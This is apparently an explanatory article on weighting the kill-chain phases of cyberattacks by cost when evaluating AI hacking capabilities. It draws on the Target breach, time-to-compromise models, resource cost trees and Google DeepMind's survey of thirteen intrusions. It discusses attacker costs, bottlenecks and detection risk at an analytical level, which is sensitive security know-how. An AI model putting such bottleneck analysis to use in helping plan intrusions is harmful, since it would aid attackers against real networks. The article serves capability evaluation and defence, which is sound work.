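# Using cost data from real intrusions to weight the phases of a cyberattack

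## What it means to weight the phases of an intrusion by cost

Intruders who attack a computer network study the target, prepare malicious software, get it inside, keep control of it, and steal or destroy data. These phases take very different amounts of time, skill and money. Some people who test AI models for hacking ability use evidence about these differences to decide which abilities to test and how much each result should count, a practice called cost weighting.

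Evaluators need some rule of this kind because they mostly test hacking in pieces. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on dangerous AI abilities, uses separate challenges in web penetration, reverse engineering and cryptography to gauge how much a model would help a human attacker. It uses tests of a complete intrusion to assess what a model can do alone. Scores on separate tests can be far apart. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since overtaken. Its success rate was 40% on staying hidden, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The plain average is about 22%. It falls to 12% if exploitation gets 70% of the weight and the other three share the rest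 equally, and rises to 33% if staying hidden gets the 70% instead.

### The seven phases of an intrusion

Cost weighting usually starts from the kill chain, a model that divides an intrusion into seven phases. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted it from US military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains*. They called it a chain because a failure at any one phase stops the attack.

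The theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013 shows all seven phases. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by US Senate Commerce Committee staff, reconstructs the theft from press and expert reports. The staff wrote it before Target had finished its own investigation, so parts of the account are conjecture.

Reconnaissance is researching and selecting targets. Simple web searches would have led the attackers to Target's supplier pages, and data hidden in the files there could have helped them map the company's internal network. One supplier was Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor with remote access to Target's systems for billing.

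In weaponization, attackers combine malicious software with an exploit (code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability) in something they can send. In the Target breach, they probably hid malware in a PDF or Office document. To read card data from Target's tills, they used a tailored version of BlackPOS, a program that sold on criminal forums for $1,800 to $2,300.

In the delivery phase, attackers get the malware to the victim. The attackers emailed it to Fazio at least two months before the card theft began, and it probably recorded the passwords they used to enter Target's network on November 12.

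Exploitation is when the intruders' code runs, whether through a software flaw or because a user opened a malicious file. The Senate staff also include the activity of the malware on the tills, which copied card details from memory as customers paid.

Installation gives the intruders lasting access. They kept their access to Fazio, moved from the edge of Target's network towards its payment systems, and began testing their malware on a few tills on November 15. By November 30 they had infected most of Target's tills.

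Command and control is the channel intruders use to direct their software from outside. How the Target intruders kept it open is unknown, but they had access for more than a month.

Actions on objectives are whatever the intruders came to do. Starting on December 2, they sent out 11 gigabytes of data over two weeks, between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to blend in with the shops' own traffic. They took details of 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

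Any estimate of what a phase costs depends on where the boundaries between phases are drawn, which is partly a matter of choice. Hutchins and colleagues put movement from one machine to another under actions on objectives, while the Senate staff describe it under installation. Other versions of the model have as many as eighteen phases, and critics object that the original focuses too much on malware and on getting past the network's outer defences. Experts also sometimes disagree on how hard a job was. A McAfee director called the Target malware "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while an official at the Department of Homeland Security thought it "incredibly sophisticated".

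### Cost, uplift and harm

Suppose an intrusion takes 100 working days, of which weaponization takes 40 and delivery 5. Their cost shares, or fractions of the total, are 40% and 5%. A phase with a large share is a bottleneck, and Google DeepMind set the threshold at 10% in a survey of its own security experts. The shares should be calculated from baseline costs, meaning what each phase costs an attacker without AI help. Otherwise, a phase whose cost AI had already greatly reduced would look as if it had never mattered.

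Uplift is how much AI improves what an attacker can do or how cheaply they can do it. Rodriguez and colleagues separate uplift in capability, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from uplift in throughput, which lets attackers work faster and on more targets. Evaluators test sub-capabilities, such as finding vulnerabilities or evading detection, which do not correspond one-to-one with phases. Evasion, for instance, matters during both installation and command and control. A weight is the number that sets how much the test of one sub-capability counts in the overall assessment.

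A cost share measures what a phase costs now, not how far AI can cut that cost or how much harm would follow from the cut. In the 100-day example, halving the work of weaponization saves 20 days, while eliminating the work of delivery saves only 5. The cost share is the most that AI could save in a phase, and the actual saving may be much smaller. *Breaking the Cyber Kill Chain by Modelling Resource Costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020) works through an attack on a ship's electronic chart display that has no outside network connection. Delivery is expensive there because somebody has to board the ship and reach the bridge, or bribe a crew member, and better software does little to reduce that expense.

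The link between savings and harm is even weaker. If BlackPOS had been free, the Target thieves would have saved about $2,000 on a haul of 40 million cards, which could hardly have decided whether they went ahead. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates these matters by design. It sets a baseline risk for each scenario with little or no AI use, estimates uplift separately, and expresses the result in terms of the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, their likelihood of success and the damage they do.

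A phase's cost is also different from its chance of success. A phase can be cheap to attempt and still fail most of the time, which its share of the total cost would not show. Costs add up across phases, whereas probabilities multiply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives each phase a probability of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded. For one type of attack the product is 0.084, but the paper estimates the same completion rate from test evidence at 0.60, about seven times as high, and does not resolve the discrepancy.

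### From difficulty ratings to prices

Rating an attack phase by phase is older than the kill chain. In 1998 Catherine Meadows of the US Naval Research Laboratory (*A Representation of Protocol Attacks for Risk Assessment*) divided attacks into phases, some of which could not finish until others had, and estimated the difficulty of each from the type of work it involved. She showed the difficulty in colours. She wanted people to be able to compare attacks even when they had no exact figures.

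Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory put figures in. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, took the expected time to break into a component as their measure of the attacker's effort. Their formula averages over three situations:

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

P₁ is the probability that the attacker already has a working exploit. In that case, the job takes t₁, which is one day. Otherwise, the attacker tries to find or write an exploit for a known vulnerability, which takes 5.8 days per attempt. The expected time for these attempts is t₂, the probability that they all fail is u, and the time until a new, usable vulnerability turns up is t₃. For an expert facing a machine with 19 known vulnerabilities, P₁ comes to about 0.6 and u to zero, so T is roughly 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. The authors admitted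 that reliable data were lacking and that they chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily".

A year later, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System*, added up such times along routes through a system that controls industrial equipment. For an expert, the quickest route took 5.9 days: one for reconnaissance, 2.9 to break in and two to take control of equipment in the field. Engineers had removed 86% of the system's vulnerabilities, but the estimated time to compromise it rose by only about 3 to 30%, depending on the target and the attacker's skill. The increase was small because the quickest route went through the weakest machine, where the number of vulnerabilities had fallen only from 19 to 11, and because reconnaissance and the final damage took as long as before.

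The Lockheed Martin paper gives no prices, but its reasoning is economic throughout. Intruders must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep an intrusion affordable, and defenders who recognise the reused parts force them to pay for new ones. Hutchins and colleagues left modelling the intruder's costs and benefits to future research.

Haga and colleagues later developed one version of this approach. For each phase, they list the resources an attacker needs. For each resource, they list the alternative ways to get it, each with a price range and a rating of how good the evidence is. The ranges add up to a minimum and maximum cost for the whole attack. Google DeepMind adopted the division into phases and the use of ranges in its survey of thirteen cases, including the Target breach.

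In 2025, DeepMind applied such estimates to the testing of AI models. The weights its framework lists for particular attack techniques reflect how common the techniques are, not their cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints an adapted version of DeepMind's picture of the attack chain. Work is still needed to tie test results to consequences. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, includes methods for connecting AI capabilities to their downstream effects among the field's priorities.

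### The argument for weighting by cost, and what it assumes

Rodriguez and colleagues call their reasoning the "cost collapse" argument. Sophisticated attacks have long required expert labour, tools and infrastructure that mostly only well-funded groups could afford. Finding a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's vendor, can take an expert months. If a model does much of that work, groups that could never afford it may be able to attempt the attack. Speeding up a step that was already quick and cheap changes much less, so evaluators should look hardest at where AI makes expensive steps cheaper. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation, with evaluators keeping a "basket" of typical attacks and tracking how AI changes the price of each phase. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025), a shorter account for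 general readers, adds that defenders can use the same bottlenecks to decide where to put their own resources.

The argument is plausible, but it leans on several premises that need evidence of their own.

Weighting the phases by cost assumes that someone can measure the cost of each phase in a common unit. An intruder spends time, money and scarce skill, and risks getting caught. There is no obvious way to convert these into one unit, and each phase's share of the total cost depends on the conversion used.

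Cost shares drawn from past intrusions also have to hold for other attackers and for future attacks. They may not hold for other attackers, since McQueen and colleagues estimate that going from full control of a computer to control of the field equipment takes an expert 2 days and a novice 90. The shares can also change from one campaign to the next, because a group that reuses its earlier tools spends little on weaponization.

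Attackers may not have to pay for the expensive phase. The Target thieves seem to have got in with a contractor's password, and nothing in the Senate staff's account suggests that they needed a zero-day. When a cheap substitute exists, a fall in the price of the expensive method saves attackers less than its old price would suggest.

Test scores must reflect how much time and effort a model would save a real attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues propose comparing the time a model takes with a human baseline, and measuring its success rate, the expertise its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on many targets. A model that does well on a self-contained puzzle may still save an attacker little time in a large, noisy network that people are monitoring.

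The last premise is that cost is what holds attackers back. Models of this type usually assume a rational attacker, who does not attack at a loss and picks the most profitable method available. McQueen and colleagues went further and assumed that risk falls in exact proportion as the time to compromise rises, though they conceded that nobody knew how attackers respond when a compromise takes longer. Even a group that has met the cost of the hardest part of an attack may gain nothing. In March 2009 Lockheed Martin received three malicious emails that its analysts judged to be part of one campaign. The first two used a PDF flaw that was already public. The third, on March 23, carried a PowerPoint file with a zero-day exploit, but the sender had reused the earlier backdoor and an internet address from the second email, and the company's defenders blocked it.

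## Time, skill, money and detection risk as measures of cost

The effort an intrusion takes is harder to measure than the effort of breaking into a safe. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how long they withstand a burglar. Bellevue University likens this rating to "adversary work factor", the effort an attacker must put in to defeat a computer system, which Schudel and Wood proposed to quantify in a 2001 report for the US defence research agency DARPA. Time is enough to rate a safe because the burglar has to stand in front of it and work. It captures only part of the effort of an intrusion, which can involve several people, months of waiting, purchased tools and a constant risk of discovery.

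### What each measure counts

Labour time is the total number of hours that people work on a phase, and calendar time is how long the phase lasts. McQueen and colleagues could not clearly separate the two in one experiment they consulted when choosing the one-day figure in their formula. Pairs of amateurs took about four hours to compromise a system, which could have meant four hours of labour in total or four hours each, making eight. McQueen and colleagues also assumed that attackers expend effort "uniformly", so that they could use days elapsed as a measure of days worked. This assumption fails for an intruder who plants a backdoor and then does nothing for six months. A later revision of their metric, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original.

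Skill does not add up the way hours do. The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, has evaluators grade the expertise an attack requires as layman, proficient, expert or multiple experts. Under its evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), several proficient people working together still count as proficient. The top grade applies only when an attack needs experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. An estimate in average working days misses this distinction, since fifty days from a typical security professional may not replace two from someone who understands a particular industrial controller. The manual grades knowledge of the target separately, from public information up to details that only a few individuals know.

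Cash spending is the money attackers pay other people, such as for servers, exploits or bribes. Total cost also includes the value of their own labour and of tools they already own. A group that buys an exploit instead of writing one moves part of its cost from labour to cash. Adding the exploit developer's working days to the purchase price counts the same work twice.

Detection risk combines the chance that a phase exposes the attackers with the loss they suffer if it does. A scan of a public website may well show up in the logs, but such scans are so common that the attackers lose little. Discovery after they have taken over the administrators' accounts can end a campaign that took a year to build. The Common Criteria manual mainly covers the chance of exposure. Its "window of opportunity" score rises with the length of access an attack requires, because longer access gives defenders more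 chance to notice.

### One campaign under five measures

In a hypothetical campaign to steal designs from a manufacturer, the attackers study the company, adapt their malware to its unusual design software with a specialist's help, and bribe an employee to plug in an infected drive. They then wait six months for the designs to be finished. The labour total includes the specialist's days, and the last column gives the chance that each phase leads defenders to detect the campaign.

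| Phase | Labour (days) | Calendar time (days) | Specialist (days) | Cash | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 40 | 30 | 0 | $1,000 | 1% |
| Weaponization | 25 | 20 | 3 | $5,000 | 0% |
| Delivery | 4 | 10 | 0 | $60,000 | 5% |
| Exploitation | 1 | 1 | 0 | $0 | 2% |
| Installation | 15 | 15 | 0 | $0 | 8% |
| Command and control | 9 | 180 | 0 | $4,000 | 4% |
| Actions on objectives | 6 | 4 | 0 | $0 | 15% |

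A different phase ranks highest in each column. Reconnaissance takes the most labour, but command and control takes 180 of the 260 calendar days. Only weaponization needs the specialist. Delivery costs the most money because of the bribe, and sending the designs out carries the greatest risk of detection.

### Converting the measures into money

Rodriguez and colleagues name time, effort, knowledge and scalability as the costs of a phase, but their survey asked experts only for days of work and direct expenses. They then priced the work at $2,000 a day, based on a salary of $500,000 a year and 250 working days. At this rate the hypothetical campaign costs $270,000. Reconnaissance accounts for 30% of the total, delivery 25%, weaponization 20%, installation 11%, command and control 8%, actions on objectives 4% and exploitation 1%.

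The specialist's three days cost $6,000, about 2% of the total, but if the attackers cannot find such a person, or cannot approach one without revealing themselves, the campaign stops however much money they have left. Rebecca Slayton describes a real problem of this kind in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). Engineers pass on much of what they know about running industrial equipment without writing it down, so attackers who want to sabotage the equipment need human spies to learn it, which is expensive and risky. An evaluator can use a higher day rate to account for scarcity when people with the skill are for hire, but when nobody is, it is better to record the skill as a condition of the attack than to invent a price for it.

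The six-month wait is also barely counted, because the attackers do only nine days of work in that time. But the wait delays whatever they hope to gain and gives the defenders six more months to find the backdoor or replace the machine it runs on.

Detection risk can be priced as an expected loss:

expected loss = p × (value of lost access + value of lost tools + value of lost secrecy)

Here p is the additional chance of detection that the phase creates. Suppose that detection would cost the attackers $1 million whenever it happened. The chances in the table then add $350,000 to the cost of the campaign, bringing it to $620,000. Actions on objectives rises from 4% to 26% of the total, while weaponization falls from 20% to 9%, just under the 10% threshold for a bottleneck.

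A flat $1 million for detection is too simple, because the loss depends on when intruders are caught and who they are. Intruders caught at delivery have no access to lose yet, and those caught sending out the last file may already have what they came for. Detection might lead to prosecution for a criminal or a diplomatic dispute for a government, or it might prompt the victim to change the stolen designs before anyone can use them.

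Lost tools are easier to value. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model an attacker who has to decide when to use something like a zero-day. Its stealth, S, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the same probability if the attacker holds it back. If V is what the tool is worth and w discounts future gains, it follows from their equation that using the tool now reduces its expected future value by

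w(P − S)V

The subtraction is needed because somebody may find and patch the flaw even if the attacker doesn't use the tool. In their example, the payoff available each year is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and P is 0.8. If S is 0.4, the tool is worth about 5.8 and each use costs about 2.1, so the attacker should wait for a payoff of at least 3. If S is 0.7, each use costs only about 0.9, and the attacker should use the tool at every opportunity.

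Good figures for P and S are scarce. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks. They also cite a finding that people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of hundreds of vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox over three years, which would put P close to 1. Both figures predate AI tools that search code for flaws, so P is probably lower now.

### Reusable and per-target costs

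Every measure so far depends on how many targets share the cost. Suppose a group pays $200,000 for an exploit and then spends $5,000 of work on each target. Across N targets, the exploit's cost share is

200,000 / (200,000 + 5,000N)

An exploit's share of the cost of an attack falls as the number of targets rises, even if the exploit and the work on each target stay the same. If the exploit costs $200,000 and the work costs $5,000 per target, the exploit is 98% of the cost of attacking one target. With 100 targets, the total cost per target falls from $205,000 to $7,000, of which the exploit is $2,000, or 29%. The exploit and the work cost the same amount per target at 40 targets. Beyond 360 targets, the exploit is less than 10% of the cost and is no longer a bottleneck.

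How often a group can reuse an exploit depends on detection. If each use has a 1% chance of exposing the exploit and making it useless, the group can expect to use it about 100 times, which gives the 29% share. At a 10% chance, the group can expect about ten uses, and the exploit makes up 80% of the expected cost. An evaluator who leaves out detection risk can therefore get the monetary shares wrong as well.

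The estimate also depends on when it is made. For a group that bought its exploit last year, attacking the next target takes $5,000 of work and risks losing the exploit. The group has already spent the $200,000, so counting it again would overstate the cost of the next attack.

Smartcard evaluators already separate the two kinds of cost by giving the "identification" of an attack and its "exploitation" their own scores, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices. Under the Common Criteria manual, identifying a vulnerability should produce a step-by-step script for attacking another copy of the product. In the smartcard scheme, more than four months of work scores 6 points for identification and 10 for exploitation, so time counts for more in the part that an attacker has to repeat. GlobalPlatform does not regard the loss of one device's unique key as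 catastrophic unless it makes it easy to recover keys from other devices.

### One measure or several

The main argument for a single measure is that cost shares require a common unit. Money is the obvious choice because attackers already trade it for time and skill. They can rent servers instead of building them, buy access instead of phishing for it, or hire someone to save a month. A criminal who attacks for profit also has to compare the cost with the proceeds, which are in money.

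A points scale avoids prices, but its designers still have to decide how much each factor counts relative to the others. The Common Criteria manual adds up scores for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. In a worked example from IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, an expert adapts an attack tool from the internet and succeeds within two weeks. The attack scores 2 for time, 6 for expertise and 4 for equipment, a total of 12, which the manual classes as "Enhanced-Basic". On the same scale, needing an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, slightly less than the 7 added by needing up to two months instead of a day. The manual acknowledges that its values are "not mathematically proven". If the attacker cannot get enough access to finish, it classes the attack as infeasible whatever the other scores.

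That exception is close to the argument for keeping the measures separate. Haga and colleagues first hypothesized that an attacker's needs could mostly be reduced to money. When they tried to identify likely attackers by matching the total cost of an attack to their assumed wealth, they found it "not a very useful way of doing this". Their tool instead rules out any attacker who lacks enough money, time, technical skill, access or willingness to break the law. They also point out that a cheaper set of resources may make an attack less stealthy. A single total hides this trade-off unless it includes a monetary value for the risk of detection.

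One compromise is to set a limit on one measure and minimise another. Haga and colleagues cite work by Kumar and others, who find the shortest time in which an attacker with a given budget can complete an attack. An evaluator could use the same approach to find the cheapest attack that needs no specialist, or the quickest one that keeps the chance of detection below 5%. This takes more work than calculating a single total, but the evaluator does not have to decide what a specialist or a month is worth.

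Evaluators should choose a measure of cost based on what they want to know. If they want to know whether AI lets more people carry out an attack, they should measure the skill a user still needs when the model helps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets its highest threshold for hacking in similar terms. As OpenAI described the threshold in 2026, a model is "Critical" if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Neither condition specifies a price or how likely the attack must be to escape detection, so a model could meet them while using more computing power than most criminals can afford. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out having reached this level. It was rewriting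 its safety rules by August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

If a group already has the skill, labour per target is a better guide to how many more victims it could attack. Calendar time matters most when attackers are racing someone, such as a vendor preparing a patch. Total cost in money, including expected losses from detection, is suited to judging whether a crime would pay.

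Long-running espionage calls for a separate measure of detection risk. CNA's *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024) suggests that staying hidden can be very difficult. In its model, which the developers checked against real-world data, intruders succeed only if they are several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than defenders are at detecting them.

Evaluators who weight phases by cost share can recalculate the shares with different day rates and detection losses to see which phases remain bottlenecks. In the hypothetical campaign, reconnaissance, delivery and installation each stay above 10% with or without detection losses. Weaponization is above 10% in only one of the two cases, so its weight would depend mostly on how much the evaluator thinks the attackers fear detection.

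## Expert estimates of what each phase costs

Attackers seldom publish what they spent, so the easiest way to estimate what each phase costs is to ask people who could do the work themselves. These experts can structure their estimates using the resource cost model of Haga, Meland and Sindre. Google DeepMind used part of the model's structure in its survey to calculate a cost share for every phase.

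### The resource cost model

*Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* uses a tree to show the resources an attacker needs for each phase and the alternative ways to get each one. AND joins the resources, because the attacker needs all of them, and OR joins the alternatives, because one is enough. A resource can be a skill, a physical object, a piece of software, something indivisible such as a password, or an action such as bribing someone.

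The main example is the attack on a ship's electronic chart display. Reconnaissance requires four resources. The attackers need the display's documentation, which they can buy or steal, and a working unit to study, either hardware for $10,000 to $30,000 or a cheaper software simulation. They also need to know which units the ship carries, which they learn by bribing an insider, and where the vulnerabilities are, which they find by scanning and testing.

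The analyst gives every alternative a cost interval. For resource j, let αⱼ be the lowest cost of the cheapest alternative and βⱼ the highest cost of the most expensive one. The total cost of the attack is then

T = [Σ αⱼ, Σ βⱼ]

where both sums run over every resource in every phase. Suppose a phase needs only a unit to study, at $500 to $1,000 for software or $10,000 to $30,000 for hardware, and a bribe of $2,000 to $5,000. The phase costs between $2,500 and $35,000. Haga and colleagues point out that a wide interval need not mean a poor estimate, since attackers may be able to do the same job cheaply or lavishly.

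However, wide intervals make the cost shares imprecise. If delivery costs $20,000 to $60,000 and the other six phases together cost $10,000 to $70,000, delivery's share could be anything from 22% to 86%.

Each alternative has a confidence value between 0 and 1 that rates the evidence for it. The model averages these values over the alternatives for each resource, then multiplies the averages to get the confidence in the total. With 20 resources at 0.9 each, the result is only 0.12. Haga and colleagues think this is natural, because every extra resource adds uncertainty. But an analyst can also lower the confidence figure just by splitting one resource into two, so the figure is useful mainly for comparing attacks modelled in the same detail.

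The modellers made their own cost estimates for the attack on the chart display. They loosely followed an attack that other researchers had carried out in cooperation with the Royal Norwegian Navy, but those researchers gave no costs. Most of the skills and equipment were fairly cheap. Delivery was expensive because the display was air-gapped, meaning it had no outside network connection. Haga and colleagues concluded that the air gap was the ship's main protection, and that an operator who allowed online chart updates would need other measures to keep delivery expensive.

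The total cost had a broad range, mostly because the attackers could either buy a hardware unit or use something cheaper in both reconnaissance and delivery. If they used the same unit in both phases, an analyst adding up the phases would have to count its cost only once. Confidence in the total was very low, partly because the model did not include the make of the display.

According to Haga's master's thesis, defenders can stop the whole attack by denying the attacker a single resource, but they have to block every alternative for that resource.

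Eight security professionals tried an early version of the modelling tool while the researchers watched, then discussed it with them. Seven said the main difficulty was telling a resource from a resource alternative. They also spent some time checking definitions to classify resources, though both problems eased with practice. All eight agreed that laying out the required resources would make people more aware of the threat, but some objected that defenders cannot make many of those resources unavailable. The trial showed that professionals could learn the method, but it did not test whether their cost estimates were right.

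Haga and colleagues recommend the model for specific attacks with few resources and alternatives. For an attack with many routes, an analyst would have to build and compare several models, which they admit "quickly becomes a tedious task".

### Google DeepMind's survey of thirteen attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues began with a list of likely bottlenecks drawn from threat intelligence from Mandiant, a security company that investigates breaches. For zero-day attacks, the list included finding the vulnerability, writing a reliable exploit and keeping the flaw secret. They then ran a survey to check such judgements against estimates of the resources each phase needs.

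They chose thirteen attacks from 2010 onwards that had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, significant economic damage or state-level espionage:

- Attacks on infrastructure: Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid.
- Destructive and ransomware attacks: WannaCry, NotPetya and the attack on Ireland's health service.
- State espionage: SolarWinds, Duqu 2.0, the Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft and the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management.
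- Data breaches: Target, Anthem, Equifax and Marriott.

Ten offensive security experts at Google each assessed two attacks. Seven of the attacks were assessed twice and the other six once. The experts received a detailed description of what the attackers did and achieved in every phase, and estimated how many days of work and how much direct spending it would take to do the same. They gave their estimates as ranges and rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

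The experts had to imagine the attacker as a Google cyber expert of median skill who had no AI tools. Rodriguez and colleagues standardized the attacker so that estimates would be comparable across groups of different ability. Otherwise, a phase might look expensive only because a clumsy group had carried it out. The experts also estimated the minimum that a sophisticated adversary might need for each phase, to avoid assuming that every attacker would repeat the original group's mistakes.

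Experts then reviewed the estimates. If two experts had assessed the same attack, each studied the other's figures and reasoning and could revise their own. If only one had, a second expert commented anonymously.

Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at $2,000 a day, based on the $500,000 salary, and calculated each phase's percentage of the total. Their 10% threshold for a bottleneck is low, because if all seven phases cost the same, each would make up about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck.

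The last column of the table converts the mean cost back into days at the same rate.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Mean share | Mean cost | Equivalent days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 | 22 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 | 103 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 | 8 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 | 10 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 | 4 |
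| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 | 9 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 | 263 |

Weaponization was the most common bottleneck and had the largest mean share, and reconnaissance was second on both measures. Bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the phases in the data breaches than in the other kinds of attack.

### What the averages cover

Rodriguez and colleagues describe the resources for weaponization and reconnaissance as averages over the attacks in which those phases were bottlenecks. The shares in the table cannot be averages of that kind, because a bottleneck takes at least 10% by definition and four of the seven shares are below 10%. They are probably means over all thirteen attacks, since such means should add up to 100% and these add up to 100.46%, though rounding the seven means would not explain the whole excess.

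Averaging over all thirteen attacks understates weaponization's share in the nine where it was a bottleneck. If its mean share over the thirteen was 35.94%, and it took less than 10% in the other four, it must have averaged between 47% and 52% in those nine.

The dollar averages could cover all thirteen attacks or only the nine in which weaponization was a bottleneck. If they cover all thirteen, weaponization cost about $2.7 million in total; if they cover only the nine, it cost about $1.9 million across those nine.

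### The effect of SolarWinds

The high figure for actions on objectives comes mostly from one case, the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a software company's updates to get into its customers' networks. Without this case, the phase's mean share falls from 17.60% to 11.00%, and its mean cost from $525,000 to $16,500.

If the shares are simple means over thirteen attacks, the two averages reveal how much of SolarWinds' cost the experts put in that phase:

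13 × 17.60% − 12 × 11.00% = 96.8%

The figure of about 97% is an inference from the averages, and it implies that the other six phases of SolarWinds together took only about 3%. One possible reason is that the original kill chain counts movement from one machine to another as part of actions on objectives, the last phase. Most of the work in an intrusion that spreads from a supplier to its customers could therefore fall in that phase.

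The same subtraction gives a cost in dollars. If the dollar averages cover all thirteen attacks, the actions on objectives phase of SolarWinds cost about $6.6 million, or 13 years of work for one expert. If they cover only the five attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck, it cost about $2.6 million, or five years of work.

SolarWinds also lowered the mean shares of the other phases. Without it, weaponization would average about 39%, reconnaissance about 21% and exploitation just over 10%. An evaluator who drops every phase with a mean share below 10% would therefore keep exploitation only if SolarWinds were left out of the sample.

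In dollars, actions on objectives is by far the most expensive phase when SolarWinds is included and one of the cheaper ones when it is not. Rodriguez and colleagues found that weaponization and reconnaissance took the most resources. That is true of the mean shares, but it is true in dollars only without SolarWinds, because averaging shares counts every attack equally while averaging dollars lets the largest operation dominate. Medians would have been a better summary for such a small and uneven sample.

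### Few experts and one employer

Twenty assessments is a small sample, and the figures for six of the attacks come from one expert, with comments from another. Four attacks had a bottleneck at delivery and three at command and control. A small revision to one attack could erase that difference, so the difference should not affect any weights. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine attacks and installation in two, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance or to one expert's habits.

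All ten experts worked for Google, so they may share training, tools and assumptions about what is easy. Peer review by colleagues would not correct an error that they all make. Google's staff may also find some phases easier than a criminal group would. A novice is likely to be slowed more when writing an exploit than when sending an email, which would change each phase's share of the total. The shares would stay the same only if less skilled attackers were slower by the same proportion in every phase.

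The high salary multiplies the labour cost of every phase equally, so it changes the phases' shares of the total only if the total includes cash expenses. For example, a phase that takes ten days of work and $20,000 in cash costs the same as one that takes twenty days and no cash if labour costs $2,000 a day. At $200 a day, the first costs $22,000 and the second $4,000. Rodriguez and colleagues asked about direct expenses, but the conversion they describe starts from days of work. If the shares leave out cash, they understate any phase in which attackers spend mainly on bribes, servers or ready-made tools.

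### Hindsight and failed attempts

The experts estimated the cost of successful attacks from descriptions of how they worked. The original attackers did not know in advance which supplier would be careless or which flaw would be useful. Someone repeating the attack can skip the dead ends, so the estimates probably understate what reconnaissance and weaponization cost the original attackers.

The total for weaponization suggests that the effect could be large. Even if the dollar averages cover all thirteen attacks, including Stuxnet, the total of $2.7 million pays for only about five and a half years of one expert's work. By comparison, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, allow one to five person-years for a single exploit, EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed over nearly a year and which WannaCry and NotPetya later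 used. Assuming a salary of $130,000 and overheads of 40%, they estimate its labour cost at $182,000 to $910,000 in 2012 dollars. They add that the true cost may be higher, because the calculation leaves out any failed attempts.

Besides hindsight, the low total could reflect the fact that the EternalBlue exploit had already leaked. It became public in 2017, before either worm appeared, so the people who released the worms did not have to develop it. An expert asked to repeat WannaCry could reasonably treat the exploit as free, or could include a year of somebody else's work. Treating it as free describes what the attack cost the people who carried it out, but including the work is more relevant to whether AI could let someone launch a similar attack without waiting for a leak.

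Whether weaponization dominates the total can depend on whether an expert counts the exploit as free. Halstead and Righetti assume that everything in WannaCry except the exploit took one to five people three to five months. Their middle assumptions give 36 person-months for the exploit and 12 for everything else, so the exploit would be 75% of the labour. Pairing the lowest figure for each part with the highest for the other gives 32% to 95%. An expert who counted the exploit as free would put its share at zero.

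Failed attempts are a separate problem from hindsight. If an attempt takes d days and succeeds with probability p, and the attackers keep trying until they succeed, the expected work is d/p days, provided each attempt is independent and takes the same amount of work. In an attack with the survey's mean shares, if half of all weaponization attempts fail and every other phase works the first time, weaponization's share rises from 36% to about 53%. A failure late in the attack can add even more work, because it may force the attackers to repeat earlier phases.

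Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt accounted for the chance of failure by asking experts how long a penetration tester, someone who breaks into systems with permission, would need for a given chance of finding a zero-day vulnerability. The experts estimated that two weeks of testing would give a 50% chance of finding a severe vulnerability in every type of project considered. If an attacker had to start afresh after each failure, the expected effort would be four weeks, twice what a record of one successful attempt would show. The estimates cover only the discovery of a flaw and are at least fourteen years old.

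### Comparing the survey with other expert judgements

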